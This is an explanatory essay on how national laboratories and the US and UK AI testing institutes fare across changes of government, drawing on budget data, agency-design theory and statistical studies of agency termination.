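# How Government Technical Institutions Survive Changes of Administration: National Laboratories and AI Institutes

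## What survival means for a public technical body

Governments keep permanent organisations for scientific and technical work: nuclear laboratories, weather services, standards institutes and, since 2023, institutes that test artificial intelligence (AI). Some outlast many governments. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, was chartered under its present name on 1 July 1946, according to its *Our History*, and fourteen presidents have held office since. Others change more often. In 2023 the US Department of Commerce opened an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its measurement and standards agency. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has had a third name, the one used in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

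Durability is the degree to which a public body keeps its existence, name, mission, money, staff and freedom to report what it finds when those in power change. Turnover is a change in who controls the executive, whether a new president, governing party or prime minister. Budget tables, official web pages and news reports can establish what a body has kept at a given date, but not why. Some losses happen without turnover, as when CAISI became CAISSI under the same president.

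Argonne and the US AI institute are both standing technical institutions, meaning public organisations with no planned end date whose main product is expert knowledge, such as measurements, tests, designs and research. They keep specialists working full time and often own the equipment those specialists need. A regulator, by contrast, can compel compliance. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and also sets national safety standards. The US AI institute tests too, but only under agreements that companies enter voluntarily. The distinction is not always clear, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a regulator, pays an outside institute to run a small technical centre for it (Gallo, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, 2026).

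Members of an advisory committee mostly have jobs elsewhere, meet from time to time and write reports. One example is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, from which President Trump has commissioned a study of AI risks. A temporary programme may have laboratories and full-time staff, but it also has an end date. Argonne led one such programme, a battery research hub, from 2012. The Department of Energy (DOE) renewed the hub's five-year mission once, and the hub ended in 2022 while the laboratory carried on. When a programme ends on schedule, that is little evidence of how durable it was.

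### The laboratories and the AI institutes

DOE has 17 national laboratories. Their staff design and maintain nuclear weapons, run accelerators, X-ray sources and supercomputers that outside researchers can use, and study materials, energy and biology. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2025) put the department's scientific, engineering and technical workforce at roughly 40,000. The laboratories vary widely in size. Ames National Laboratory's *At a Glance* (2025) reports the equivalent of 306 full-time employees and operating costs of $64 million in 2023, whereas Sandia, a weapons laboratory, spent $4.6 billion of federal research money in 2024. Gallo's figures for sixteen of the laboratories add up to about $21.3 billion for that year. Those sixteen are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which universities, non-profits or companies run for a government sponsor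 under long-term agreements. The government generally owns the site and buildings, but the contractor employs the staff, so federal restrictions on pay and hiring mostly do not apply to them. At the seventeenth, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, DOE manages the work itself.

The US AI institute is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, and the government runs it directly rather than through a contractor. NIST describes it as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems, which the administration now calls "super intelligence". Its staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. They also assess foreign systems and help write voluntary standards. The unit receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News, which is less than a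 sixth of Ames's operating costs.

The UK AI institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in early 2025. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, calls it the world's first government-backed AI safety body. Its researchers evaluate advanced models before and after release, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They also publish methods and safety reports, build testing tools, and study risks such as misuse and deception by AI systems. The institute began as part of a government department, not as a separate public corporation, and the state employs its staff directly. Its annual budget is about $80 million, roughly eight times that of the US AI institute.

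The two sets of bodies therefore differ in age, size, legal form and employer. If one set proves more durable, the comparison alone cannot show which of these differences is responsible.

### Law, money and staff: the basic terms

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes again over a veto. Undoing it takes another statute. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the agencies, which the next president can revoke with a signature. Many bodies are created even less formally, by a department head using powers the department already has. The US AI institute began this way. Codifying such a body means writing it into statute.

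Under Executive Order 14347, the Department of Defense uses "Department of War" as a secondary designation, as Gallo notes. The president could add that title by order, but only Congress can replace the name set in statute.

Congress funds public bodies in two steps. An authorization creates a body or programme, or sets its duties and spending ceilings. An appropriation, normally annual, provides the money. A body that is authorized but receives no appropriation exists only in law. The national laboratories depend mainly on the energy and water bill, about 80 per cent of which typically goes to DOE, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). An explanatory statement usually accompanies the bill and gives more detailed direction, according to the same service's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations*. The Federation of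 American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration* notes that the statement for fiscal year (FY) 2026 gives no guidance on how DOE should divide its money among laboratories. Each laboratory's funding depends on the budgets of the programme offices that pay it.

The president begins the yearly budget process with a request, which has no legal force. The request shows what an administration wants, and it is a mistake to count a proposed cut as an actual one. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) shows how much a request can differ from what Congress does. For DOE's Office of Science, which oversees ten of the laboratories, the president requested $7.14 billion for FY2027. Congress had provided $8.25 billion the year before, and the House bill offered $8.53 billion. The administration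 also requested $1.2 billion for its new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, but the House bill gave that office no money.

If Congress has not passed the annual funding bills by 1 October, when the fiscal year starts, it can pass a stopgap law (a continuing resolution). Agencies then keep spending at roughly the previous year's rate, for weeks or sometimes for the whole year, and new programmes usually have to wait. Without a stopgap, much of the government shuts down.

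Impoundment means that the executive withholds money Congress has provided. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president propose that Congress cancel funds and, while Congress considers the proposal, withhold them for 45 days of session. If Congress does not agree, the executive must release them. If the president makes the proposal in the last weeks of the fiscal year, the money can lapse before the 45 days are up, and whether this is legal is disputed. Moving money between programmes differs from impoundment because the total is still spent. The Federation of American Scientists reports that DOE shifted funds from solar, wind, hydrogen, vehicle and building technologies to fields such as geothermal and water power. A laboratory that depends on solar research can lose its income through such a shift even if the department spends its full budget.

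A reduction in force is the formal procedure a federal agency uses to abolish posts. Rules on notice, type of appointment, length of service, performance and veteran status govern who leaves and in what order. These rules protect federal employees, such as those at NIST, but not a contractor's employees, who are subject to the contractor's own employment terms.

In Britain, which has no equivalent of the American division between president and Congress, the prime minister decides which department does what and can move a function from one to another. Officials call this a machinery of government change, and it usually needs no new Act of Parliament. If a statute gives the function to a named minister, the government can normally transfer it by order. A unit with no Act of its own, such as the UK AI institute when it was founded, can change department or title in a day.

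### Six things a body can keep or lose

Each part of durability needs a test that an outsider can apply using public evidence. The right-hand column describes the usual situation in the United States.

| Part | What to observe | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Whether a distinct unit with its own staff still does the work, under any name | Congress for a statutory body; the department head for one that rests on an executive decision |
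| Name | The title on official documents and the date of each change | The department, unless the title is in statute |
| Mission | The published duties, set beside what the body actually produces | The department or the White House; Congress through authorization |
| Money | Dollars enacted and dollars spent, in a single data series | Congress, within limits set by how the executive spends |
| Staff | Headcount, vacancies, and whether a permanent head is in post | The agency for federal employees; the contractor for its own |
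| Freedom to publish | The dates and kinds of findings that appear, including unwelcome ones | The agency's leadership or the White House |

Whether a body still exists is the easiest part of survival to check and the least informative. The existence of DOE's Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up former nuclear weapons sites, is not in doubt. Yet GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the office's staff fell from 1,272 to 856 between FY2023 and FY2025, which left 45 per cent of the posts it needed vacant. Some cases are also borderline. Argonne's branch in Idaho became part of Idaho National Laboratory in 2005. The site and its work continued, so it would be odd to count this as a death, though Argonne itself had left the state.

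Within a single year, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado survived as an institution but lost its name and some of its staff, and its mission changed. It laid off 114 employees to fit the president's priorities, according to E&E News' *How Chris Wright is remaking the national labs*. Some months later, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Renames NREL “National Lab of the Rockies”* (2025) announced the new name, effective the same day. The department tied the change to a wider mission in applied energy, where the laboratory had historically emphasised renewable sources. Over the same period, Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory under the same department, faced a proposed funding increase from $4.9 billion to $5.8 billion.

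Names are an unreliable guide to survival, because laboratories have been renamed without suffering a defeat and have kept their names while their work changed a great deal. Los Alamos dates from 1943, but the words "National Laboratory" were added to its name only between 1979 and 1981, according to the Oppenheimer Science and Energy Leadership Program's *The DOE National Laboratory System*. Berkeley dates from 1931, and the words were added to its name in 1995. Argonne was chartered for research in "nucleonics", and its scientists now also work on batteries, quantum networks and supercomputing.

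A body's mission is harder to establish than its name because official descriptions vary with the audience. In slides from March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the US AI institute, including the adoption of American AI and competition with China. None of the five mentioned testing for dangerous capabilities, which features prominently on the institute's own web page. Relying on either description alone would mislead, so researchers need to compare the institute's stated duties with its output. If a body is re-scoped, meaning that it stays open but works on different things, the change may be visible in its output before any official document mentions it.

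Several measures can show a trend in a laboratory's funding, provided that the same one is used for the start and end of the period. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2025) put the renewable energy laboratory's budget authority at $350 million in FY2025 and $100 million in the request for FY2026, a cut of 72 per cent. Utility Dive, working from the same year's budget justification, reported a fall from $686 million to $299 million, or 56 per cent. The laboratory's federally funded research spending in FY2024 was $848 million, according to Gallo's table. Budget authority is permission to commit new money, while spending also draws on earlier years' balances and on work for other agencies.

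Staff losses can begin before a budget is cut. While the FY2026 cuts were still only a proposal, press reports said the renewable energy laboratory and Pacific Northwest were each considering up to 1,000 layoffs. DOE's spokesperson told Utility Dive that the contractors had discretion over personnel. Headcount figures also don't reflect instability in leadership. The US AI institute's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the successor resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has been acting director since. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House. That report and ABC News's account of informal reporting lines to a White House office both rely on unnamed officials. If both are right, control of the institute's staff has shifted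 without any change to its place in the law or the budget.

Freedom to publish is the hardest part of survival for outsiders to observe, because reports can stop appearing for many reasons. The US AI institute still publishes guidance on methods but seems to have stopped publishing results on named systems. NIST has invited comments until 22 February 2027 on the institute's draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people attempting a task. The latest result for a named system on the institute's page concerns GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, and still carries the CAISI name. ABC News reported in November 2026 that Congress had begun asking in August why such reports no longer appeared. It also reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research, which is too broad given the draft guide. Counting publications by type can reveal the gap in results, but not whether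 political pressure, a staff shortage or something else caused it.

One of these parts can change without the others because different people control them, and some are much easier to change. A president needs a public argument and majorities in both chambers of Congress to abolish a statutory body, but the energy secretary can rename a laboratory by issuing a press release. An official who dislikes a body but cannot close it may still leave its top post empty, change its duties or hold back its reports, and few voters will notice. The parts also affect one another. Less money usually means fewer staff, and a body may survive because it gave up its first mission for one that the new government wanted. Argonne's move beyond reactors and the renewable energy laboratory's move beyond renewables would both count as changes of mission, but Argonne's happened over decades as its scientists took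 up new fields, while the department announced the renewable energy laboratory's. A record of durability therefore has to include who made each change, as well as whether the body still existed afterwards.

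## Theories of why some agencies are hard to undo

Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied why politicians establish some public bodies by statute and others by executive decision, and whether the choice still matters after those politicians leave office. Their theories can identify designs that should be hard to reverse, but not how often they are reversed. Most of these political scientists had American regulators in mind, whose decisions help some groups and cost others money, so the theories may apply less well to laboratories.

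### Building against one's successors

According to Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford, a coalition of legislators and interest groups that has just won a new agency knows that its opponents may soon run it. The coalition therefore gives up some of its own control over the agency to deny control to them. Wikisum's *Moe*, archived student notes on his 1989 chapter *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, lists the usual methods: writing a detailed mandate, relying on professional staff who will resist interference, keeping political appointees few, finding the agency a safe place in the government, and making its decisions resemble a court's. Moe argues that the coalition would not choose such a design on technical grounds, since a rigid mandate hampers the agency's friends as well as its enemies.

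The losing side usually has enough votes to demand concessions, and it asks for ways to intervene in the agency's work and slow it down. Moe gives the example of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety. Labour unions, worried about future governments, burdened it with awkward rules meant to force it to act, and business obtained a fragmented structure. This kind of design makes an agency difficult to run, even though it may also protect it from being undone.

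Murray Horn, who worked at New Zealand's Treasury, argues in *The Political Economy of Public Administration* (1995) that durability is part of a bargain between legislators and interest groups. The groups give support now in return for a policy that will benefit them for years. They offer less support because the legislators can't bind the next legislature. In Horn's account, legislators solve this problem by placing the policy with an agency that later legislators cannot easily influence.

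Matthew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast focus on procedure. Legislators can't watch every decision an agency makes, and agency officials know more than legislators do. As Moe (2005) describes their solution in *Power and Political Institutions*, the coalition that passes the law also sets decision procedures and reporting requirements, which steer the agency even when nobody is watching. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, describes a second use of such rules. The House, the Senate and the president may all prefer a new policy to the existing one but fail to agree on it because each suspects that another will alter it later. Specific statutes and restrictive procedures make agreement possible by preventing such changes, especially by the president.

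Procedures do not always favour the people legislators meant to help. Balla's *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines a reform of the fees that Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, pays doctors. The responsible agency had to publish its plans and take comments, and it responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. Congress may have influenced the agency by other means, but it did not do so through this procedure.

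Lewis raises a more general objection to both Moe and the McCubbins group. A coalition protects its agency because it may lose the next election, but if it loses, the new majority can repeal the protection. The difficulty of passing laws therefore cannot fully explain why some agencies are hard to undo. Lewis adds that Congress often does not want to close the agencies it has shielded from presidents.

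To illustrate his reasoning, suppose that policies lie on a scale from 0 to 100 and the median member of Congress is at 50. Closing an agency takes time and political effort, so suppose this member considers it worthwhile only if the agency's policy is more than 30 points away. An agency shielded from presidents might stay at 45, near the position of the Congress that founded it, and be safe. An agency that follows each president might be safe at 30 under one but in danger at 85 under the next. Ratings of politicians' positions from 1947 to 1996 fit this account because the congressional median moved much more slowly than the presidency.

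Fixed terms for agency heads and rules reserving seats for both parties limit presidents but do little to make closure harder. Lewis found that agencies with these rules still tended to last longer, which favours his explanation over one based only on the difficulty of legislating. This support is indirect, because he had no measure of the policies that agencies pursued and assumed that those shielded from presidents stayed closer to Congress.

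Congress also shields agencies that are not regulators. The description of Lewis's *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* lists the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for the weapons laboratories, as an example.

### Counting those who must agree

A veto player is a person or chamber whose agreement is needed to change a law or decision. For an agency created by statute, the veto players are normally the House, the Senate and the president. Moe observes that creating an agency may take a strong coalition, but a weaker one can protect it, as can a few members who defend it when someone threatens it.

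A body could be much more likely to survive if the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to end it than if the president can end it alone. Suppose that after each turnover each of the three wants to end it with probability 0.4, independently of the others and of earlier turnovers. All three agree with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so the body survives one turnover with probability 0.936 and four with probability 0.936⁴, or about 0.77. If the president can end it alone, those probabilities fall to 0.6 and 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. The 0.4 is invented, but requiring all three to agree makes survival more likely at any value between zero and one.

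The assumption of independence is doubtful because members of one party tend to want the same things, so the preferences of the House, the Senate and the president are correlated when one party holds all three. If their preferences always matched, all three would want closure with probability 0.4, and the statute would add no protection. The table combines the two cases by varying how often a turnover aligns the three preferences.

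| Share of turnovers after which the three preferences coincide | Chance that all three want closure | Chance of surviving four turnovers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 0.77 |
| A quarter | 0.148 | 0.53 |
| Half | 0.232 | 0.35 |
| All | 0.400 | 0.13 |

If preferences coincide after even a quarter of turnovers, an agency's chance of surviving four turnovers drops from about three in four to about one in two. Lewis found that agencies were more likely to be terminated under unified government and when a new party held the White House.

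Other features of Congress make repeal harder. Most bills need more than a bare majority in the Senate, so a party can hold the House, the Senate and the presidency and still lack the votes for repeal. A statute also tends to give an agency allies on the committees that write authorizations, while a body without one can usually rely only on the committees that provide the money. Even a party that wants to close a body may not spend scarce legislative time on it. An estimate for a real agency would have to include all of these factors.

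The calculation also covers only whether an agency continues to exist, not what it does. Lewis cites a study of the National Labor Relations Board, whose members serve fixed terms, which found that presidents gained control through new appointments in about two years on average.

### Agencies that presidents create alone

Many agencies never had the protection of a statute. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) examined 425 agencies founded between 1946 and 1995 and found that the executive had created 245 of them. Department and agency heads set up 172 by order, which is how the US AI institute began. Presidents created 43 by executive order, and another 30 came from reorganisation plans, which took effect unless Congress objected. That route closed after a 1983 Supreme Court decision.

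Presidents keep more control over agencies they create without legislation. None of the agencies founded by executive or departmental order had appointees with fixed terms, compared with nearly a third of those founded by legislation. The next president inherits this control, including the power to close the agencies. Agencies founded by executive order lasted 8.8 years on average and those founded by legislation 17.6, although both averages are too low because some agencies still existed when the count ended.

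Presidents accept the weaker form because the alternative is often no agency at all. Howell and Lewis give the example of the Fair Employment Practices Commission, which Franklin Roosevelt created by executive order to investigate racial discrimination in defence industries. Congress could not then have passed any civil rights measure, and Roosevelt paid for the commission from discretionary funds. A bill to establish it in statute with real enforcement powers never left committee. Despite the commission's weak legal basis, its function outlasted it. Under each of the next four presidents, a new body took up the work with stronger powers, ending with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission under Lyndon Johnson.

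Agencies created by statute may last longer partly because they were popular from the start. A president with broad support in Congress will usually seek a statute, because it lasts longer, while one without that support is more likely to prefer an executive order. Lewis controlled for political conditions at each agency's founding and still found that agencies created by statute lasted longer. But he could not measure how strongly each agency's clients supported it, so that support may explain some of the difference.

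### Why money works the other way

A statute stands until someone repeals it, but an annual appropriation runs out unless the House, the Senate and the president agree on another. The veto players who protect a body's legal existence can therefore cut off its money by failing to agree. With the same invented numbers, each of the three wants to keep funding the body with probability 0.6, and all three do with probability 0.216. If each turnover required a separate agreement, the body would survive four turnovers with probability of about 0.002. Howell and Lewis argue more generally that congressional inaction on an agency's funding has the same effect as open opposition. The Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on science, kept its statute but lost all its funding.

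Agencies often survive, mainly because Congress does not vote on them one at a time. A single bill may fund several departments, and its drafters cannot re-examine every line, so many agencies continue from year to year even though a majority might oppose them individually. A member who wants to end one small agency has to get it removed from a bill that colleagues need for other reasons. Stopgap funding laws have a similar effect.

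Those colleagues may resist. In 1992 the House voted to cut funding for the salaries of staff on the Council on Competitiveness, which reviewed regulations for the first President Bush. According to Howell and Lewis, the Senate restored the money after Bush threatened a veto. The council survived because Bush was prepared to fight for it, but few politicians would hold up a large spending bill to protect the US AI institute. The institute costs little, so it is an unlikely target, but for the same reason it may have few defenders if someone does single it out.

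### Reputation and organised supporters

The theories so far concentrate on an agency's design at its founding. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, looks instead at what officials do afterwards. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a history of American agencies in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, he argues that officials at the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture gained room to act on their own by earning a reputation for work that nobody else could do. They also built support among groups with different political loyalties, and politicians then found it politically damaging to overrule them.

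An agency can also lose its reputation, and Lewis, drawing partly on Carpenter's work, lists large and visible failures among the reasons for closing agencies. If Carpenter is right, the freedom to publish is especially important for a technical body, because outsiders can hardly value a laboratory's or testing institute's work if they never see its results.

Eric Patashnik, another political scientist, argues in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that reforms outlast the coalitions that passed them by changing who has something to lose. After the United States deregulated air travel, airlines rebuilt their businesses around open competition, and a return to the old system became hard to imagine. The tax reform of 1986 produced no comparable body of supporters, and Congress gradually restored special tax breaks. A lasting policy does not always mean a lasting agency, since the Civil Aeronautics Board,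 which had regulated the airlines, closed in 1985.

An agency can gain supporters of this kind quickly. John F. Kennedy created the Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers to poorer countries, by executive order after Congress had failed to act. Republicans objected to its cost and to the way he had set it up. Howell and Lewis report that by the time Congress considered a statute, the organisation had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries. Closing it would have meant fighting the groups that had formed around it.

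Support may also depend on events outside an agency's control. In *From classical to progressive liberalism*, Foster and Warren trace broad political backing for agencies to changes in the balance of power among social groups. If they are right, doing good work and carefully cultivating allies may not be enough when an agency's natural supporters are losing influence.

### Where the government controls the legislature

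A statute should protect an agency less in a parliamentary system. In Britain, a new government that wants to abolish a statutory body usually has the votes, because it normally has a majority in the House of Commons and the House of Lords can delay most bills but not block them permanently. There is one main veto player, so in the earlier calculation the chance of surviving four turnovers is closer to 0.13 than to 0.77. The statute still gives some protection to a body that few ministers care strongly about, since the government has to find parliamentary time and defend the closure in public.

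Coalition government makes repeal harder, because each partner can refuse to support it. Where two parties alternate in power, politicians have reason to protect agencies in other ways. Lewis summarises work by Moe and Michael Caldwell, who argue that governing parties in such systems deliver benefits early, spread them widely and help the beneficiaries to organise. Like the supporters Patashnik describes, these beneficiaries make repeal difficult, as veto players do in Washington. Horn's account of commitment applies here too, and Johnson, in *Murray Horn Revisited*, considers it consistent with parliamentary democracy, where lasting agreements are also difficult to secure.

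Lewis also reports Rui de Figueiredo's argument that, in systems with few veto players, rivals who often replace each other in office are more likely to cooperate than to insulate their programmes, because each will soon need the other's restraint. The argument is weaker where one party expects to govern for a long time.

### Whether governments should be able to undo an agency

The usual argument for insulation is that it protects expertise. Specialists may spend years learning skills that few other employers want, and they have less reason to do so if each election could end their work. Policies that depend on a president's personal direction are also unstable. *Administrative States*, an article in the Texas Law Review, describes such policies as open to immediate challenge and easy to reverse, and cites the transition from Obama to Trump as an example.

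Stephenson's *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy* makes a less familiar argument, that some insulation can serve the majority better than direct political control. It points out that even politicians who respond to voters almost always hold positions to one side of them. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, the typical voter is at 50 and presidents alternate between 20 and 80. The presidents average 50, but each is 30 points from the voter. An agency that moved only halfway from 50 toward each president would range between 35 and 65, never more than 15 points from the voter. The argument supports only moderate insulation, because officials who answer to nobody may hold views further from the voter's than any president's.

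Elected governments nevertheless have a strong claim to redirect public bodies. The president and vice-president are the only officials chosen by the whole American electorate. Lewis warns that as protected agencies accumulate, presidents become less able to do what voters elected them to do. In *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, James Q. Wilson, a scholar of bureaucracy, lists several ways officials can acquire too much power, including when an administration is too large for popular control and when a public bureaucracy is placed under private control. Private control is a possible objection to contractor-operated laboratories.

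Moe adds that people who lose a vote over an agency still have to live under it. If its founders have made it nearly impossible to change, the losers may gain very little from winning the next election.

As a senator in the late 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the nation's waterways, and said that transport "should be no political football". As president, he found transport policy incoherent and spread across agencies he could not direct, and he came to favour a single department under presidential control.

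An agency's durability is also no sign of its quality. The veto players who save a good laboratory from a hostile president will also save a poor one from a president who wants to improve it, and loyal clients may defend an agency because it serves them at everyone else's expense. For technical bodies, separating priorities from findings eases part of the dispute over political control. A new government has a good claim to decide whether a laboratory should study solar power or nuclear reactors, but a much weaker claim to decide what the measurements show or whether anyone may see them.

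## Statistical studies of how long agencies live

Researchers who study agency survival take a list of public bodies, record when each began and ended, and work out which kinds lasted longer. They estimate the risk that an agency ends in a given year and how much that risk differs between, for example, agencies with and without a statute. They cannot establish that the statute made the difference, because politicians choose an agency's legal form and may give statutes to agencies that would have lasted longer anyway. Most of the lists also omit laboratories, so the results apply to the national laboratories only indirectly.

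### Kaufman's count and the yearly risk

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the best-known early count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He traced 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 148 still existed in 1973, while 27, or 15 per cent, had gone. According to Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, Kaufman considered an agency dead only when the boundary around its group of people had disappeared, so a change of name alone would not have counted.

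A hazard rate is the chance that an agency which has lasted until now will end in the next year. If that chance, h, is the same every year, the share of agencies that survive 50 years is (1 − h)^50. In Kaufman's study, 148 of 175 agencies survived, a share of 0.846. The fiftieth root of 0.846 is about 0.9967, so h is about 0.3 per cent a year. At that rate, about half of any group of agencies would still exist after two hundred years.

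This rate is too low for government as a whole. Every agency in the sample had already survived until 1923, and comparing two dates missed any agency that began and ended between them. In the data that Boin and colleagues collected on 63 bodies from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, 1933 to 1936, 43 had ended before 1973, so a comparison of lists from 1923 and 1973 would miss all 43.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, points out that Kaufman also looked only at agencies within executive departments, which may last longer than independent ones. Lewis gives Kaufman's result as 27 deaths among 421 agencies, but the 15 per cent figure is better because the 421 include agencies founded after 1923, which could enter the sample only by surviving until 1973.

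### American agencies founded since 1946

Lewis avoided these problems by starting from the United States Government Manual, the official directory, and its appendix of abolished agencies. He listed 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997, including those that closed during that period. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended. His article gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

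The newer agencies died at more than ten times Kaufman's yearly rate, although their 59 per cent death toll is only about four times his 15 per cent. The percentages don't account for how long each agency had in which to end, which was 47 years for one founded in 1950 but only seven for one founded in 1990. If all 426 had faced the full 51 years, 59 per cent would mean a risk of 1.7 per cent a year. Lewis's data cover only 6,550 agency-years (one agency in one calendar year), or about 15 years per agency. Dividing 251 deaths by 6,550 gives a rate of 3.8 per cent a year.

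The two yearly rates measure different things. Kaufman followed established agencies in executive departments and rarely counted a reorganisation as a death, while Lewis followed new agencies across the whole executive and counted many reorganisations as deaths. The published totals are not enough to work out how much of the gap comes from each difference.

Lewis used a statistical method called a Cox model to estimate how much each factor multiplied an agency's yearly risk of ending, without assuming how that risk changes with age. The risk was about 67 per cent higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was founded. Unified government roughly doubled the risk, and war more than doubled it. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action.

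A new majority in the House made no clear difference by itself, but it mattered when the same party also took the White House and the Senate. Lewis puts the combined increase in risk at 236 per cent, apparently by adding the separate percentages. In a Cox model the effects multiply, and his printed coefficients imply a risk nearly five times that of an agency under divided government with no change of party since its founding.

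That large estimate rests on little evidence, because between 1946 and 1997 the Republicans held the presidency and both chambers only in 1953 and 1954. It therefore depends on closures in those two years and on what later happened to agencies founded then. The White House changed party six times in the period. Lewis adjusted his margins of error for repeated observations of the same agency, but not for reorganisations that can close several agencies at once.

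There is only weak evidence for the Wilson Quarterly's report that smaller agencies were more likely to vanish. In the main model, agencies with their own line in the federal budget had a slightly lower risk, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Lewis got a similar result when he used budgets instead. These data give little support to the idea that a small budget makes the US AI institute vulnerable, though it may be vulnerable for other reasons.

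When an agency in these data died, its work often continued. When Congress eliminated the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the commission's remaining functions. The Wilson Quarterly mentions the Council on Economic Policy, founded in 1973, which a new Economic Policy Board absorbed a year later.

### How the risk changes with age

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether agencies grow safer as they age. Anthony Downs and Theodore Lowi expected the risk of being abolished to fall steadily from the first year as an agency gathered resources and loyal clients. Theories of insulation suggest that the risk rises with age, because the coalition that founded an agency is strongest at the start and later breaks up.

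Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed that the risk first rises and then falls. In their model, a politician cannot know at the outset whether a new agency will be competent or loyal, and learns about it only from occasional scandals and failures. Closing the agency is expensive and practically irreversible, so the politician waits. Closure comes when the evidence of failure passes a threshold:

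threshold = cost of closing the agency + value of waiting for more evidence

Few agencies close soon after they are created, because they have had little time to fail. The risk of closure rises as failures accumulate, then declines because most of the agencies that perform badly have already closed. For example, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated savings institutions, in 1989 after hundreds of those institutions had collapsed.

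Carpenter and Lewis tested the model on 398 agencies from the earlier data, leaving out those meant to be temporary. By 1997, 227 of the 398 (57 per cent) had ended, and the median survival time was 12 years. The risk of termination peaked at about five years of age, or between five and twelve when estimated with methods that fit a smooth curve.

The evidence that the risk later fell is stronger than the evidence that it first rose. The risk in the fifth year was clearly higher than in several later years, including the ninth, tenth and thirteenth. The test comparing the fifth year with the first gave a value of 2.71, below the 3.84 that researchers conventionally require for statistical significance.

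The average risk can also fall with age without any single agency becoming safer. If a government founds 100 agencies, half with a constant risk of 10 per cent a year and half with a constant risk of 1 per cent, the average risk is 5.5 per cent at first. After 20 years about 6 of the higher-risk agencies and 41 of the lower-risk ones remain, and the average risk among them is 2.2 per cent. The age of the national laboratories could reflect this kind of sorting as well as any protection they gained over time. The curve gives some reason for concern about the US AI institute, which is about three years old, because many agencies of that age were approaching their years of highest risk.

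Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies created by departmental order had roughly two-thirds the yearly risk of termination of those created by executive order, and that agencies created by statute had roughly half the risk of those created by departmental order. The comparison between statute and departmental order is the closest available evidence on whether codifying the US AI institute would help it survive. But it is based on how agencies were first created, and Congress might choose to codify an existing body for reasons that already make it likely to last.

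Budget deficits protected agencies, contrary to what most people expect. An agency's chance of surviving for 50 years was more than 15 percentage points higher if the government always ran a large deficit than if it always ran a surplus. Carpenter and Lewis attribute this to the cost of closing an agency, which includes severance pay, moving the work elsewhere and concessions to the agency's supporters. The result weakened when they allowed for the number of new agencies founded each year, because the government may close old agencies in good times to make room for larger ones.

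Evidence from the New Deal bodies suggests that the effect of an agency's design can also change with age. Boin and colleagues followed their 63 bodies until 2007, when 16 still existed. Just over half had lasted 12 years or less. Bodies headed by a board or commission were at higher risk of ending than others at first, but at lower risk after about six and a half years. Bodies independent of any larger organisation showed a similar pattern, with the risk becoming lower after about five and a half years.

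Boin and colleagues found that creation by law made no clear difference to how long a body lasted once they allowed for other factors, although bodies created by law lasted 37 years on average and the rest 23. A planned end date made no clear difference either. Party turnover cannot explain most of the deaths, since 83 per cent of them happened under a Democratic president and Congress. Eight of the 63 bodies were relief organisations set up to deal with the poverty and unemployment of the early 1930s. They lasted about eight years on average.

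These findings are less secure than they look because they rest on only 47 agency deaths, and deaths provide most of the information in a survival study. Boin and colleagues argue that 1,854 agency-years are enough for robust conclusions, but their fullest model of agency structure estimates 20 coefficients from those 47 deaths. The estimated ages at which the effects reverse could easily have been different.

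### British public bodies

Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, found that a change of governing party in Britain had almost no effect on the survival of the previous government's agencies. They had expected a large effect because a British government normally controls the House of Commons. They followed 723 arm's-length bodies, which ministers do not direct day to day, from 1985 to 2008, and recorded 420 terminations in 5,713 agency-years.

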